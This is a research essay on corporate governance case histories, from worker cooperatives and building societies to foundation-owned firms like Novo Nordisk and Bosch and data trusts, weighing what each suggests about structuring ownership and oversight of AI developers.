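Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of Huawei's board, replied that the union held the shares for employees because Chinese law allows a company like Huawei no more than 50 registered shareholders (Huawei, 2019). The union committee organised activities such as sports clubs and had no role in the business. Employees elected 115 representatives, with one vote per share, and these representatives chose the directors. If the company closed, its remaining assets would go to the employees who held shares. Jiang also said Ren could veto only certain matters, but these included changes to the governance rules and nominations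 to the board.

In *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, the legal scholar Hawes largely accepts this account of the union and finds no evidence of state ownership. He concludes that employees own Huawei collectively but that senior managers dominate it. With one vote per share, a manager with 500,000 shares would outvote 49 junior colleagues with 10,000 each. Hawes also thinks that 32 of the 115 representatives' seats probably go to senior managers automatically. If he is right, managers would need to win only 26 of the other 83 seats for a majority. A rule introduced in 2013 gives smaller holders some protection by letting employees with 15% of the votes block certain major decisions.

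Whichever account is right, ordinary employees have a much larger share of the profit than of the control. They can't choose a board that Ren opposes, because he can veto nominations. The same representatives elect both the directors and the supervisory board meant to oversee them. Outsiders can verify little of this, partly because the union committee has no published rules.

### When outsiders bear the cost

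Histories of worker-owned companies mostly cover jobs, pay and survival. They rarely record what the owners did when they could have profited by harming people outside the company, which is the question that matters most for AI.

After Fagor closed, the Mondragon group's rules gave unemployed members priority over temporary workers for vacancies in its cooperatives. The group asked its cooperatives to plan for the end of temporary contracts so that former Fagor members could take some of those jobs. Arando and Arenaza Bengoa say that the cooperatives applied the rules flexibly and that very few of the changes were traumatic. Even so, Mondragon protected its members partly at the expense of temporary workers, who had no vote.

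There is less evidence about wider harm. In an interview with the Great Transition Initiative, a speaker said that Mondragon was doing more to protect the environment than it publicly disclosed, a claim outsiders can't easily check. Environmental restrictions limited logging in the plywood industry, but it is unclear whether the cooperatives' members ever chose to hold back. Jiang said that Huawei's shareholding employees feel obliged to oversee its compliance with the rules, but his examples of restraint were commercial, such as staying out of property development.

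United's pilots did press for something that would also protect other people. In 1998 they wanted rest bunks on the Boeing 777s that United planned to fly across the Pacific. The company offered to install them by 2001 and provide other places to rest until then. The pilots pursued this through union bargaining, which they could have done without owning shares. They also had a personal reason to care about safety because they were on the same plane as their passengers. The staff of an AI developer would seldom share the danger in this way.

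## Case histories of customer-owned and member-owned companies

United's pilots could see firsthand how managers ran the airline, but customers who own a company usually know little beyond its prices and service. The University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives (2025) surveyed several kinds of cooperatives and found that worker-owned ones had the highest turnout in board elections.

### Why so few members vote

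In much of rural America, households and businesses own the cooperative that supplies their electricity. In more than 70% of these cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of the members vote for the board, according to *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?*, a study by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American campaign group. Turnout is this low even though members can't easily switch to another supplier and so have good reason to care who runs the cooperative.

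Each member can sensibly choose not to vote. Suppose better directors would save every household $100 a year, and a single vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting is then worth one cent a year to the voter, even though better directors would save 20,000 households a total of $2 million a year.

A small group can therefore keep control for a long time. When Randy Wilson ran for the board of Jackson Energy Cooperative, he lost to a large number of proxy votes, which members sign over for someone else to cast, according to CleanTechnica's *Being Black Still A Barrier To Rural Cooperative Board Membership* (2016). The boards also tend not to resemble the members. Of the 2,190 electric cooperative directors whose race researchers could determine for ACORN International's *Beyond Backward* (2022), 12 were Hispanic. These boards make important decisions, which in northern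 Michigan cover electricity rates, the choice between clean and fossil fuels, and the supply of power to data centres, according to the Groundwork Center.

Low turnout doesn't always mean that a cooperative is badly run. According to ILSR's article, turnout between 2006 and 2011 averaged 4% at Roanoke, 17% at Farmer's Electric in Iowa and 31% at Kauai in Hawaii, all of which ILSR considered progressive. Members may not vote because they are content, but the directors of a badly run cooperative can give the same explanation.

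### Votes for a windfall

British building societies are savings and mortgage lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. A 1986 law let them become ordinary banks if their members agreed. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the 15 largest societies converted, taking about 80% of the sector's assets with them. Members received shares or cash in return, worth around £35 billion in 1997 alone, according to The CFO, a trade publication.

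Suppose each member gets £1,000 for agreeing, and the new bank's interest rates are then a quarter of a percentage point worse for both savers and borrowers. A saver with £2,000 loses £5 a year, so the payment covers 200 years of losses. A borrower with a £60,000 mortgage loses £150 a year and is worse off within seven years. But a £1,000 payment is much easier to notice than a slightly higher interest rate.

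Some people, known as carpetbaggers, opened accounts only to vote for conversion and collect the payout. Bradford & Bingley's directors wanted it to remain mutual, but a saver named Stephen Major forced a vote in 1999. In a rare defeat for managers, the members overruled the board and voted to give up their control.

Elsewhere, managers often favoured conversion. The CFO reported that Halifax, Woolwich, Northern Rock and Alliance & Leicester all cited access to outside capital as a reason to convert, yet Halifax soon planned to return £1 billion to its shareholders. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, examined each conversion and concluded that it was necessary only where a larger company took over a small society. *Conversion, performance and executive compensation in UK building societies* (2004) found that directors of converted societies received large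 pay rises that company performance did not justify, and suggested that the prospect of higher pay may have encouraged conversion.

By early 2009 none of the converted societies was still an independent bank. The government had nationalised Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley's mortgage business in 2008, and Halifax had become part of Lloyds. Taxpayers took on the risks of the banks that failed, although members who had sold their shares early kept their windfalls. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* gives the fate of each society.

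Some building societies that stayed mutual also got into trouble during the financial crisis. Nationwide, the largest remaining society, absorbed three smaller ones that were struggling, according to Co-op News. The studies of American thrifts are better evidence than these British cases that shareholder ownership encourages risk, because they compare many more institutions.

Nationwide had refused to convert even though many of its members were carpetbaggers, people who had joined in the hope of a windfall, as Prosser recalled in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers*. From 1997, the surviving building societies protected themselves by making new members sign over any future windfall to charity. This works like a partial asset lock. It doesn't bind earlier members, but it gives carpetbaggers no reason to join. No building society has floated on the stock market since Bradford & Bingley in 2000.

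### The Co-operative Group and its bank

The Co-operative Group, a British business with supermarkets, pharmacies, funeral homes and about 8 million members, chose a different defence against carpetbaggers. From 2001, ordinary members could vote only for local committees. Those committees elected regional boards, which elected most of the Group's directors. Candidates had to serve two years at each lower level, so a new member needed at least five years to reach the Group's board.

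The Group later asked Paul Myners, a former Treasury minister, to review this system. In *Report of the Independent Governance Review*, Myners (2014) found that it gave some real protection from predators but that its drawbacks were unacceptable. In 2013 about 238,000 people voted, or 8.5% of those who received ballot papers and 3% of all members. Only about 35 people were eligible for the 15 seats that the regional boards filled. Ordinary members couldn't attend the Group's general meetings or vote on major acquisitions.

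One such acquisition nearly destroyed the Group. In August 2009 its bank merged with Britannia, a building society more than twice the bank's size. *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014), an investigation that the bank and the Group commissioned, found that the merger caused many of the bank's later difficulties. Britannia had £3.7 billion of corporate loans, largely on commercial property. The bank had checked these loans only cursorily and allowed £284 million for losses on them, but by June 2013 it had written off £802 million.

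Britannia was also a mutual, and its riskier lending had paid for most of its members' annual bonus. Members of a mutual can therefore benefit from risky lending without knowing where the money comes from.

The bank also lost £298 million on an abandoned computer system and set aside £269 million to compensate customers for mis-sold insurance. Regulators wanted it to hold more capital to absorb losses, and in June 2013 they judged it £1.5 billion short, a sum equal to about 88% of the capital it had held six months earlier.

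The Group was the bank's only shareholder, so the bank lacked the regular scrutiny that investors and analysts give a listed bank. Kelly wrote that, apart from the regulator, "if the Group was not monitoring the Bank, no-one was". None of the Group's regional directors had held a senior job in a bank. In 2010 the Group chose one of them, Paul Flowers, to chair the bank over a candidate with more than 40 years in financial services. Kelly thought the selection panel had placed great weight on having a champion of the cooperative movement.

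The elected directors cared about ethics. The Group's board rarely challenged the bank, and when it did, it usually asked whether the bank was living up to cooperative values. But the directors lacked the knowledge to find problems that managers didn't point out, and the bank mis-sold insurance even though it called itself ethical. Elected directors of an AI developer could likewise care about safety without knowing which test results to ask for.

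Expertise alone might not have prevented the crisis. After the merger, eight of the 22 directors on the bank's own board were independent professionals, some with banking experience, and Kelly was surprised that the board had not raised more concerns. RBS, which had ordinary shareholders until the government rescued it in 2008, had the second-largest shortfall relative to its capital, at 37%. Kelly blamed the Group's particular system of elections, not cooperative ownership in general.

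The Group couldn't raise money by selling shares in itself. It hoped to keep control of the bank by turning some of the bank's bonds into shares, but hedge funds and other bondholders had enough votes to block the plan, according to Euromoney's *Co-op blinks first*. Bondholders ended up with 70% of the bank. In 2017 a second rescue cut the Group's stake to 1% and left five hedge funds in control, Co-op News reported. The bank returned to mutual ownership in January 2025, when Coventry Building Society completed its purchase, according to Co-operatives UK's *Coventry Building Society completes acquisition of The Co-operative Bank* (2025). London South East's *Coventry Building Society to buy Co-op Bank for 990 mln* reported that Coventry had not let its members vote on the deal.

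Myners wanted the Group's board to consist of executives and independent directors with experience of large businesses. Every member would have one vote in electing them. A separate council of about 50 elected members would question the board and protect cooperative values.

John Thanassoulis of Warwick Business School objected that independent directors would be "almost unassailable" if members had no seats on the board, according to the University of Warwick's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*. Myners answered that members would regularly vote on the directors. However, a committee with more independent directors than council members would choose the candidates, so members could approve or reject directors but would have little say in who stood. In August 2014 the Group adopted a compromise, with a mostly independent board, some directors nominated by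 members, and a members' council.

### Two member revolts

The American outdoor retailer REI chooses its directors much as Thanassoulis feared. Members may put themselves forward, but a board committee picks the candidates, only one for each open seat, according to Singletracks' *REI members reject all 2025 board nominees, including two incumbents* (2025). REI no longer lets members get onto the ballot by petition, holds annual meetings in person, or publishes its board's minutes, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *REI Co-op Members Back Workers, Reject Board-Imposed Candidate Slate*.

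In 2025 the committee left two candidates backed by the REI Union off the ballot, and the union urged members to vote against all three of the board's candidates. REI had also drawn criticism for initially supporting a Trump appointee (Sanford, 2025, *REI Co-op members reject company board picks after union campaign*). All three of the board's candidates lost, including two sitting directors.

REI members cast about 115,000 votes, which the union thought was probably a record, according to GearJunkie. REI has more than 20 million members, so well under 1% of them voted. The union informed and organised voters, which no single customer had much reason to do. It also had its own reasons for wanting a different board, and another organised group could have used the same low turnout for a worse cause.

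REI's members could reject the board's candidates but couldn't elect the union's candidates. In February 2026 they elected Rose Marcario, a former head of the clothing company Patagonia, and Charles Sams, a former director of the National Park Service, and re-elected Ted Philip (REI, 2026). The two newcomers seem likely to appeal to people who buy outdoor gear, so the members' revolt may have influenced the board's choice of candidates.

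Nationwide's members had their first contested election since 2005 in July 2026. James Sherwin-Smith stood without the board's support and lost with 12.49% of the vote, according to Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026). About 618,000 of the 9 million eligible members voted, a turnout of roughly 7%, up from about 4% the year before.

Nationwide's ballot has a "Quick Vote" box, which lets a member follow all the board's recommendations with one tick. In 2025, 87% of voters used it, according to *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) by ShareSoc, which campaigns for individual shareholders. In 2026, each tick counted as a vote against Sherwin-Smith. If 87% of voters used the box again, only about 80,000 people voted on each item separately, and nearly all of them would have voted for Sherwin-Smith, who received 75,939 votes. This is only a guess, because the published results don't show how many people used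 the box.

Members of a successful building society can reasonably follow the board's advice when they vote, but such votes do little to check the board. Nationwide's members didn't get a vote at all on its largest-ever strategic decision, the purchase of Virgin Money.

### Visa's well-informed owners

Before its 2008 listing, the card network Visa belonged to more than 20,000 financial institutions, according to Gulf News' *Visa to restructure organisation and list shares*. insideARM reported that several very large banks generally controlled it. These banks had far more reason to monitor Visa than a household has to monitor the electric cooperative it partly owns. If a bank earns $1 billion a year from cards, raising that by 1% is worth $10 million, enough to pay a team of specialists to watch the network.

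Retailers didn't own Visa's network but paid fees when customers used its cards, and many of them sued. Visa gave legal claims and access to capital as reasons for going public. Analysts thought the lawsuits were pushing Visa towards a structure that would bring in more cash, according to CU Times' *Visa unveils plans to restructure, go public* (2006). Visa also had the example of its rival Mastercard, whose shares had opened at $46 and since closed as high as $70.

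The banks knew they might lose influence. An analyst told Digital Transactions that the banks liked having "a sleepy, compliant payments utility". They went ahead anyway, perhaps because large banks no longer feared that the network would exploit them. By then they could threaten to issue Mastercards instead, which gave them some of the protection that ownership had once provided.

Being well informed made Visa's banks better monitors, but it didn't stop them from selling. Visa put the banks' shares in separate classes and restricted their sale, then later offered holders of one class a way to start selling. They accepted for about 98% of the shares, worth more than $100 billion in total, according to Davis Polk's *Visa Class B stockholder liquidity program and $100 billion exchange offer*. Visa Europe's member banks kept it in 2008 but sold it to Visa in 2016.

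### If users owned an AI service

If an AI service gave each of its 500 million users a vote, 25 million people would vote at 5% turnout, about what large building societies get. At 0.5%, closer to REI's turnout, 2.5 million would vote, and a government, rival company or political movement could plausibly organise enough people to win.

An attacker could also create fake members. Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026) states that savers need at least £100 in their accounts to vote, but anyone can open a free AI account. The service would have to check identities and perhaps require a year of paid use. The Co-operative Group's experience is a reason to keep such rules light, since members needed five years to reach its board, and this kept out capable people as well as carpetbaggers.

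Users would struggle to judge board candidates because the company would control most of the information about its models. Some would probably ask the company's own chatbot how to vote. Any directors they elected would need technical staff who answered to them and not to management. Otherwise, they could become as dependent on managers as the Co-operative Group's directors were. Users might be more useful as a check on the overseers, with the power to reject them and an independent organisation to warn of problems, as the union did at REI.

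Users would be strongly tempted to sell. If the company were worth $1 trillion, each of its 500 million users would get $2,000, enough to pay for more than eight years of a $20 monthly subscription. The building societies could impose their remedy only on new members, so it would work best if the company adopted it at the start.

Large business customers would be better monitors because, like the banks that owned Visa, they would have the resources to watch their supplier closely. But those banks had little reason to protect retailers, who had to sue to protect themselves. People outside an AI company could also sue, but a lawsuit would come too late for the victims of a catastrophe.

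## Case histories of companies owned by trusts and foundations

Members of a British building society could vote to sell it and keep the money. Trustees and foundation directors can't keep the proceeds of a sale, so they have less reason to sell. But they also have no members who can vote them out, and many choose their own successors.

Founders created most of these structures by giving away companies that were already profitable. They divided the votes from the money in different ways.

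| Company | Who has most of the claim on earnings | Who has most of the votes | Who chooses the controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | A charitable foundation, with about 94% of the capital | A separate industrial trust, with 93% | The trust's own partners |
| Zeiss | The Carl Zeiss Foundation, the sole owner | The same foundation | The science ministries of two German states |
| Novo Nordisk | Outside shareholders, with about 72% | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, with 77% | Mostly the foundation's own board |
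| Hershey | Outside shareholders | A school's charitable trust | The trustees |
| Patagonia | A nonprofit, with 98% of the shares | A purpose trust, with all of them | The founder's family |
| Organically Grown Company | Investors with limited returns, and the trust | A purpose trust | Five groups, including staff and farmers |

### Bosch and Zeiss

Robert Bosch founded Bosch, a German company that now makes car parts, tools and appliances. Since 1964 a charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, has owned nearly all of the company's capital but no votes. The votes belong to the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a partnership that owns almost none of the capital. Most of the company's profit stays in the business.

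Bosch's separation of voting rights from financial interest removes a conflict that the OpenAI Foundation faces. The Industrietreuhand would lose almost nothing if Bosch gave up a profitable product, and the charity, which would lose a lot, can't vote. But the Industrietreuhand's partners include current and former Bosch leaders, so they may see the company much as its managers do. German law adds a check by giving employees half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, who normally comes from the owners' side, can break a tie.

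The diesel scandal tested whether this arrangement would protect outsiders. From 2008 Bosch supplied about 17 million engine control units to carmakers, and some contained software that let cars pass emissions tests while polluting more on the road. Outside researchers and American regulators uncovered the cheating at Volkswagen. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision. The Industrietreuhand had no financial reason to tolerate the software, but that did little to protect outsiders if nobody told it what the software did. Trustees of an AI developer could have the same problem if nobody told them about a model's dangerous abilities.

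The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his shares in the Zeiss optics company and the Schott glassworks. His statute capped even top managers' pay at ten times the average worker's and put the foundation under government supervision. After the Second World War, American troops moved leading staff to the west. In 1948 the Soviet zone's authorities took half of the foundation's business by nationalising the works in Jena, which no statute could have prevented.

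Until 2004, Zeiss and Schott were legally parts of the Carl Zeiss Foundation, so they had no shares to sell and each was exposed to the other's debts. The 2004 reform made each a stock company with the foundation as its only shareholder. The foundation may not sell those shares, but the companies can bring investors into their subsidiaries. In 2016 the Dutch company ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes optics for its chipmaking machines. Those machines print the most advanced AI chips, so the arrangement has worked for at least one demanding technology.

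### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the clearest recent case of a foundation using its power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which reports having 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. Its share of the votes is larger because A shares have ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy. The foundation owns every A share, and its articles forbid it to sell them, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. If the foundation is disappointed with the company, it therefore can't sell its controlling stake, as other investors usually could, and must either change the company or accept it as it is.

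Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* describes "a clear arm's length structure" meant to keep the foundation at a distance, in which the investment company nominates two directors and the board stays independent.

In 2025 Novo was losing American customers to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price was falling sharply. The foundation asked to be closer to the board's discussions and supported a change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Sørensen, the foundation's chair, who had run Novo from 2000 to 2016, began attending board meetings as an observer. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced 9,000 job cuts.

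The foundation then disagreed with the board about who should sit on it. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that Helge Lund, the company's chair, wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Lund, his deputy and five independent directors agreed to leave, noting that the foundation had most of the votes. Sørensen told analysts that the board had been "perhaps too slow" to recognise changes in the American market, according to *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025). He told the media, "This is a huge failure."

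Shareholders met on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. They elected Sørensen as chair along with three other new directors, while the four employee-elected directors stayed. Sørensen remained chair of the foundation, so the same person now led both the company's board and the body that was supposed to supervise it from a distance. He gave up the chair of the investment company, but Britt Meelby Jensen, one of the new directors, was becoming that company's vice chair, according to Novo Holdings (2025).

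Other shareholders could object to the board changes but not prevent them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that California's teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes. The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Some investors were more sympathetic. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen quoted a fund manager who listed Novo's "strategic missteps", such as launching Wegovy without enough factories, and thought shareholders might accept weaker governance for a while.

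Investors reacted fairly calmly. Novo's shares fell 2.4% on the day of the announcement and about 5% within the week. They had already lost more than half their value over the previous year.

After the November vote, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, and the board planned to restore an independent majority in March. At the March meeting, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, Novo Nordisk (2026) reported. Sørensen also chairs the board's People & Governance Committee. He has promised to stay only two or three years, and his stated tasks include finding a successor. According to BioSpace, he told investors that this was "not at all" the governance the foundation wanted for the future.

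The business has improved since. In November 2026 Novo raised its sales forecast for the year from a fall of up to 6% to between a 2% fall and 2% growth, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). Much of the improvement came from a weight-loss pill. The new board may deserve some credit for how the company sold the pill, but not much for inventing it, because drugs take years to develop and this one went on sale only months after the vote. Meanwhile, the finance chief became the eighth member of top management to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025, according to Jeppesen and Vestergaard's *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the low average turnover of managers that Thomsen and colleagues found at Danish foundation-owned companies.

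The Novo Nordisk Foundation did well on several of the accountability questions. It could replace the company's board and did so in under a month, its chair knew the business from the inside, and the company kept running. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had to take Sam Altman back within four days of firing him. But the foundation had an easier task, because it was supporting the chief executive against the board, and the staff had no popular leader to defend.

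The foundation also intervened to make Novo move faster and regain its "growth momentum" (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It had money at stake too, since its investment company's assets fell by 34% in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. An AI developer's foundation with the same incentives might dismiss a board for delaying a model while a rival took the developer's customers. Novo is good evidence that a foundation owner can act, but not that it will act to protect outsiders.

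*Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the dispute had confirmed her foundation's decision to go in the opposite direction. If the foundation has red lines, she said, the brewer needs to understand them. This approach would suit an AI developer well, because a foundation that had said in advance which releases it would block wouldn't have to improvise during a crisis. The dispute also did not put off Niels Peter Louis-Hansen, who announced in September 2026 that he planned to put his stake in the medical company Coloplast into a new foundation, according to *Louis-Hansen satser på fondsmodellen i skyggen af Novo* (Ferslev, 2026).

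### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust in 1909 for a boarding school for orphans, and he later gave it his company shares. By 2002 the trust had about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. More than half of its wealth was in this one stock, which is risky for a charity with children to support. The trustees decided to sell the company and spread the money across other investments. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office had reportedly raised diversification with them some months earlier.

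When the trust's plan to sell Hershey became public in July 2002, the company's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Employees and residents of the town of Hershey protested, fearing that a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to block any sale, and it issued an injunction in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

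The Hershey trustees were probably acting in the school's financial interest when they tried to sell the company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was protecting the town of Hershey, whose residents could vote but were not the people the trust had been set up to support. Pennsylvania then changed its law so that a charitable trust must notify the attorney general before it sells control of a company like Hershey.

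For an AI developer, this case is encouraging because a public official stopped a sale that the controlling owner wanted, within weeks, on behalf of people who had no ownership stake. It is also worrying because the harm Fisher cared about was local and visible to voters. An attorney general might react just as strongly to a developer moving its headquarters, and less strongly to a small chance of a catastrophe in another country.

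Later disputes concerned the trustees, who choose their own successors. In 2006 the trust paid about $12 million for a struggling golf course, well above its appraised value. The sellers included local business people, among them Hershey's chief executive at the time, who also sat on the trust's board. The attorney general's office investigated and did not find that anyone had broken the law, but a 2013 settlement tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and pay. After another investigation, a 2016 settlement limited trustees to ten years of service and capped their pay at $110,000 a year, and several long-serving trustees left.

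The school's alumni association had already sued after the attorney general and the trustees agreed to undo parts of an earlier reform. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the association had no right to bring the case, which meant that nobody else could challenge the trustees if the attorney general was satisfied.

### Patagonia and Organically Grown Company

In September 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, the founder of Patagonia, gave away the outdoor clothing company. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the total. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, an environmental campaigning nonprofit that receives whatever profit Patagonia doesn't reinvest. At the time the company was worth about $3 billion and made a profit of about $100 million a year.

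As at Bosch, the body with the votes doesn't get the money. The trust approves Patagonia's directors and any change to its charter. But the family chooses the people who run the trust and has kept seats on the company's board, so for now the founders still have much of the control, though they have given up the wealth and most of the incentive to sell. The arrangement will face a harder test when people who never knew Chouinard have to decide what he would have wanted.

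Early results are good for Patagonia's nonprofit owner, which gave away about $71 million in roughly its first 16 months. But the company's workers still faced the kind of demand that ordinary companies make. In 2024 Patagonia told about 90 customer service staff to move closer to one of its offices or leave.

Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor, transferred its ownership to a purpose trust in 2018. It bought out its farmer and employee owners with money from lenders and investors who accepted limited returns. Farmers and customers help elect the trust's committee. It is the only one of the six companies that gives outside business partners a formal say in choosing its overseers.

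Neither trust has had to overrule managers in a public dispute like Novo's. Both companies also sell products with limited and fairly well understood dangers. The two companies show that a founder or a group of owners can make such a trust work legally and commercially for several years, which is useful but modest evidence.

### Whether the trustees answer to anyone

The general objection to these structures is that trustees who appoint one another answer to nobody. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote, and members of a cooperative can at least attend meetings. A self-appointing board may become lazy, grow too fond of the managers it is supposed to watch, or pay itself too much, and nobody inside the structure can remove it.

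Hershey is the defenders' best example of public supervision, because the attorney general forced trustees out and changed their rules. But seven years passed between the purchase of the golf course and the first settlement, and trustees' pay and land deals are much easier to judge than whether they understood a safety report. Denmark's business authority checks whether industrial foundations follow the law and their own charters. It doesn't review commercial decisions, so Novo's minority shareholders had little to gain from complaining to it. Zeiss has the strongest form of public supervision, since government ministries help run its foundation, but this would be uncomfortable for an AI developer whose models the same government wanted to use.

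Delaware and Oregon allow purpose trusts to name an enforcer. A named enforcer is more promising in theory, because that person could be an AI expert. But none of these six companies has a well-documented case of an enforcer taking the trustees to court.

Reporting duties have a better record than one might expect. Novo had to disclose that most of its shareholder-elected directors weren't independent, and it publicly set a date for fixing that. The large funds' disapproval was also public. None of this gave anyone more votes, but it made the foundation explain itself and promise that the arrangement was temporary. Novo discloses this much because it is listed on a stock exchange. Bosch and Patagonia are private, so outsiders know far less about how their controllers make decisions.

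The objection that self-appointing trustees answer to nobody is therefore partly right. In most of these cases they do answer to somebody, mainly about money and loyalty to the purpose, but they answer to almost nobody about whether they judged a danger correctly. Elections by outside groups, as at Organically Grown Company, would address this more directly than another layer of supervision, but they risk the low turnout and organised campaigns that trouble customer-owned companies.

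### Capital on the scale of AI

None of these companies had to raise anything like the $141 billion that Mowshowitz counted for Anthropic. Bosch grew for decades from its own profits, and its largest acquisition, a heating and cooling business, closed in 2025 and cost about €7.4 billion. Zeiss received €1 billion from ASML. Hershey was a mature business when its trust was tested, and Patagonia and Organically Grown Company are far too small to be useful comparisons.

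Novo Nordisk is the biggest of these companies, but money mostly flows out of it to shareholders. It paid them 11.70 kroner a share for 2025, or about 52 billion kroner (nearly $8 billion) in total. Its foundation is also rich enough to help it. In 2024 the foundation's investment company bought the drug manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion and sold three of Catalent's factories to Novo Nordisk. Even the full Catalent price is about a fiftieth of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing.

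The foundation could keep voting control of Novo through a very large fundraising. It holds 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, so the A shares must make up about 24% of Novo's capital. Novo could issue new B shares equal to 1.7 times all its existing shares before the foundation's votes fell to half, at which point the foundation would own only about 10% of the capital.

It is hard to find investors who will buy shares on those terms after watching the controlling owner use its power. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Kongskov that the Novo dispute could hurt international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. Novo can tolerate that for years because it doesn't need their money. A developer that has to raise billions every few months would find it harder to raise the next round, and its trustees would know this when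 they decided whether to intervene.

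## Trials of data trusts and data cooperatives

Supporters of data trusts hope that ordinary people, without shares or board seats, could restrain a developer by refusing it data, as investors can by refusing it money. People would pool their rights over their data and appoint trustees to bargain with developers. If a developer's terms were unacceptable, the trustees would deny it access to the data.

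### Competing trusts

One person who withholds data makes no difference to a large company, and few people have time to study how companies use their data. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, addresses these problems by proposing many trusts with different aims. One might give data freely to medical researchers, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. People would choose the trust that suited them and switch if they changed their minds.

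The trustees would exercise their members' legal rights, such as those under Europe's data protection law, and would owe the members undivided loyalty. They could draw a salary but not profit from the data. If members sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted loyally and prudently. The requirement of undivided loyalty led Delacroix and Lawrence to reject a rival proposal by the law professor Jack Balkin, who wanted companies that collect data to take on duties of loyalty themselves. They compared such a company to a doctor who owns shares in the maker of the drugs she prescribes.

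The plan works only if trustees can move data between companies and have it erased. Erasure is the weaker power, because a company can sometimes refuse if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data.

Competition between trusts could also weaken their bargaining position. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from a set of medical records. A trust that held all such records could ask for nearly that much. If two trusts held equally useful sets, the developer would need only one of them, and each trust would have a reason to undercut the other.

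### What happened in the trials

The earliest British trials were meant to increase data sharing. In early 2019 the Open Data Institute, a nonprofit, finished three short pilots paid for by the British government. One looked at data for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, where academics who collected data and developers who wanted to use it had conflicting interests. Another, with the waste charity WRAP, concerned food waste in supply chains. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, covered parking spaces, charging points for electric cars, and energy use in social housing.

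The institute found strong demand for data trusts and thought they could help where the parties' interests conflicted. But the pilots ended with recommendations and a request for more money, and the wildlife group still needed funds to set up a trust. Because the participants wanted to share data, the pilots provide little evidence about whether a refusal would restrain anyone.

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was planning a waterfront district full of sensors in Toronto. In 2018 it proposed an independent body, later called the Urban Data Trust, to approve the collection of data in public places, including collection by Sidewalk Labs itself. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser that October because other companies would not have to remove identifying details when they collected the data. Critics also pointed out that the Urban Data Trust would not legally be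 a trust.

A year later Sidewalk dropped the idea in an agreement that gave the lead on data rules to Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site. The agency could win this concession because it controlled the land Sidewalk needed to build the district, and few holders of data have such leverage. Sidewalk abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide which research projects may use it. Account holders can become members, with one vote each. In one project with University Hospital Zurich, thousands of people recorded their pollen allergies through an app. MIDATA could grow one project at a time because each study recruited its own participants. Medical researchers normally need patients' consent, and MIDATA gave them a convenient way to get it. An AI developer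 that can find its data elsewhere has less reason to work with a data cooperative.

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, pooled data from gig drivers about their trips and earnings. Drivers could use the results to decide when and where to work, and the cooperative could sell summaries to city transport agencies. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) quotes the researcher Divya Siddarth, who cited Driver's Seat among cooperative structures "already succeeding" in small ways. But the ride-hailing companies collected the same data automatically from every driver, so Driver's Seat, which had to recruit drivers one by one, could not deprive them of anything by withholding its data.

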